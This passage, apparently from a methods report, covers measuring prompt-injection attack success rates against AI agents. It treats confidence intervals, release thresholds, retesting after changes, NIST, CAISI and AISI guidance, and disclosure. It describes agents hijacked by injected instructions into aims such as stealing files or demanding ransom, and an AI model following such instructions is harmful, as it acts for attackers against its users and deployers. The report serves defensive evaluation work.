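If no attacks succeed, the team can't estimate this correlation and has to use other results, such as those from runs with the safeguards off. In the invented study, if every run were independent and equally risky, model B's 24 successful attacks would probably come from about 23 different scenarios. If they all came from five scenarios, the repeated runs would add very little information.

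NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's performance on a benchmark's own questions from its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Repeating the benchmark's questions can make the first estimate very precise, but the second stays uncertain unless testers add questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. A company usually cares about the wider set, because attackers won't restrict themselves to its 200 test scenarios. The UK's AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluation data with repeats nested inside questions and subjects.

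Whether repeated runs are independent matters for choosing between A and B. The agent's attack success rate is 3.0 points higher with A than with B. If all the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is 1.3 to 4.7 points. If the repeats always agree, the interval is −0.8 to 6.8 points, so A might be no worse than B. Comparing the two models scenario by scenario will usually narrow the interval, because some scenarios are hard for both.

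Detecting smaller differences takes more data. A team needs about 900 independent runs per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate from a 2.5% rate at the 5% significance level. Shaw calculated that even a drop from 60% to 35% takes 62 attack scenarios per condition to detect, more than the 43 in his own study.

### What the results allow a company to do

Single calls are enough for a first screening. If simple payloads often work at an entry point that outsiders can reach, the company can drop the model unless a safeguard reliably stops the attack. But a strict cutoff can remove the wrong models. In the invented study, a 4% cutoff would keep only A, and a 10% cutoff would keep A, B and C.

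The company should use the agent's results to choose among the remaining models. B and C differ by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance, so the company can choose between them on price or usefulness. If larger studies keep finding the same order in both tests, the company could rank new models by single calls and test only the best few in the agent.

To estimate losses, the company needs the full agent's attack success rate at each entry point with safeguards on, not just a ranking. It can then put those rates into the earlier reweighting formula.

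A team that approves releases based on attack success rate should set a limit in advance and check that the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the measured rate, is below it. A limit of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 independent runs with no successful attacks, or about 4,700 with one. A limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 runs with no successful attacks. The runs should use adaptive attacks and the safeguards that the company will deploy. Even then, the result covers only attacks like those tested.

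The company also has to consider how much damage a successful attack could do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Further testing may not remove that risk. An expert at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". If even one successful attack would be intolerable, the company should remove the permission that makes it possible.

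### When to test again

A bridging study describes one version of an agent. Which parts the team has to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or fallback model | Every step from reaching the payload to harm | Both tests |
| New tool | Entry points and the actions an attacker can request | Both tests for the new tool, and a sample of old cases |
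| New memory feature | Whether a payload returns in a later session | Agent runs that span several sessions |
| Wider permission | Which actions the agent can complete | Agent runs with safeguards on |
| New way of summarizing or labeling text | What the model reads | Both tests |

The sample of old cases matters because a new tool's description may enter the context of every task, even those that don't use the tool. A wider permission may not change the model's first response to a payload, so the single-call results can still be valid even though the agent has become more dangerous.

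Some changes happen without the team's knowledge, for instance when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. To detect them, the team can regularly run a fixed set of single model calls. A sudden change in the results is a reason to repeat the agent tests, but stable results don't prove that the agent is still safe, because an update might affect only the agent's later steps.

### What official guidance covers

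CAISI's post on hijacking tests, last updated in December 2025, supports much of this procedure. It recommends adaptive attacks, repeated attempts and separate results for each attacker goal. In its example with five goals, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so the average combined attacks of very different severity. The post does not include a recommendation to test the same payloads on the model alone.

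Newer guidance is broader. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft that covers models and agents. The draft gives advice on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of government institutes, leaves out adversarial testing and agent evaluations. For agents, it refers readers to sources including AI 800-2, a protocol from the evaluator METR, and the work of Rabanser and colleagues, who did not test adversarial attacks.

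NIST's latest draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), could help a team name its entry points and attacks consistently. NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and adds an index of them, but intends it as a basis for future practice guides. NIST published the draft on November 9, with comments due by December 18.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which CAISSI (formerly CAISI) helped write, gives advice on agents that act without authorization. But its definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an adversary directed, so it doesn't cover an agent following an injected instruction. A company that uses this definition for its incident log would need a separate category for prompt injection.

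NIST's ARIA program combines model tests, adversarial tests and field tests with human users, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. A bridging study could connect such levels of testing by using the same payloads in each.

### What to disclose

Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, tool providers and users. Each of them needs enough detail to judge whether a result applies to its own system. A report on a bridging study should include:

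- the claim the team set out to test, and any limit it set in advance
- the versions of the model and scaffold, their settings, and any fallback model
- the tools, memory, permissions and safeguards that were active
- the entry points that attackers can reach, including those the team did not test
- where the payloads came from, whether the team selected them for their success, and what the adaptive attacker knew
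- the numbers of scenarios, distinct payloads and repeats, and any runs the team excluded
- counts for each step from exposure to action, by entry point and attacker goal
- the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with and without safeguards
- the scoring rules, confidence intervals and assumptions about repeated runs

Shaw's software saves much of this automatically. It records the model, the defense, the code version, a complete trace of every scenario and a cryptographic hash of the test suite. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A company that doesn't want to give its payloads to attackers can publish only the hash. An auditor with private access to the payloads can then confirm that the team used those same payloads.
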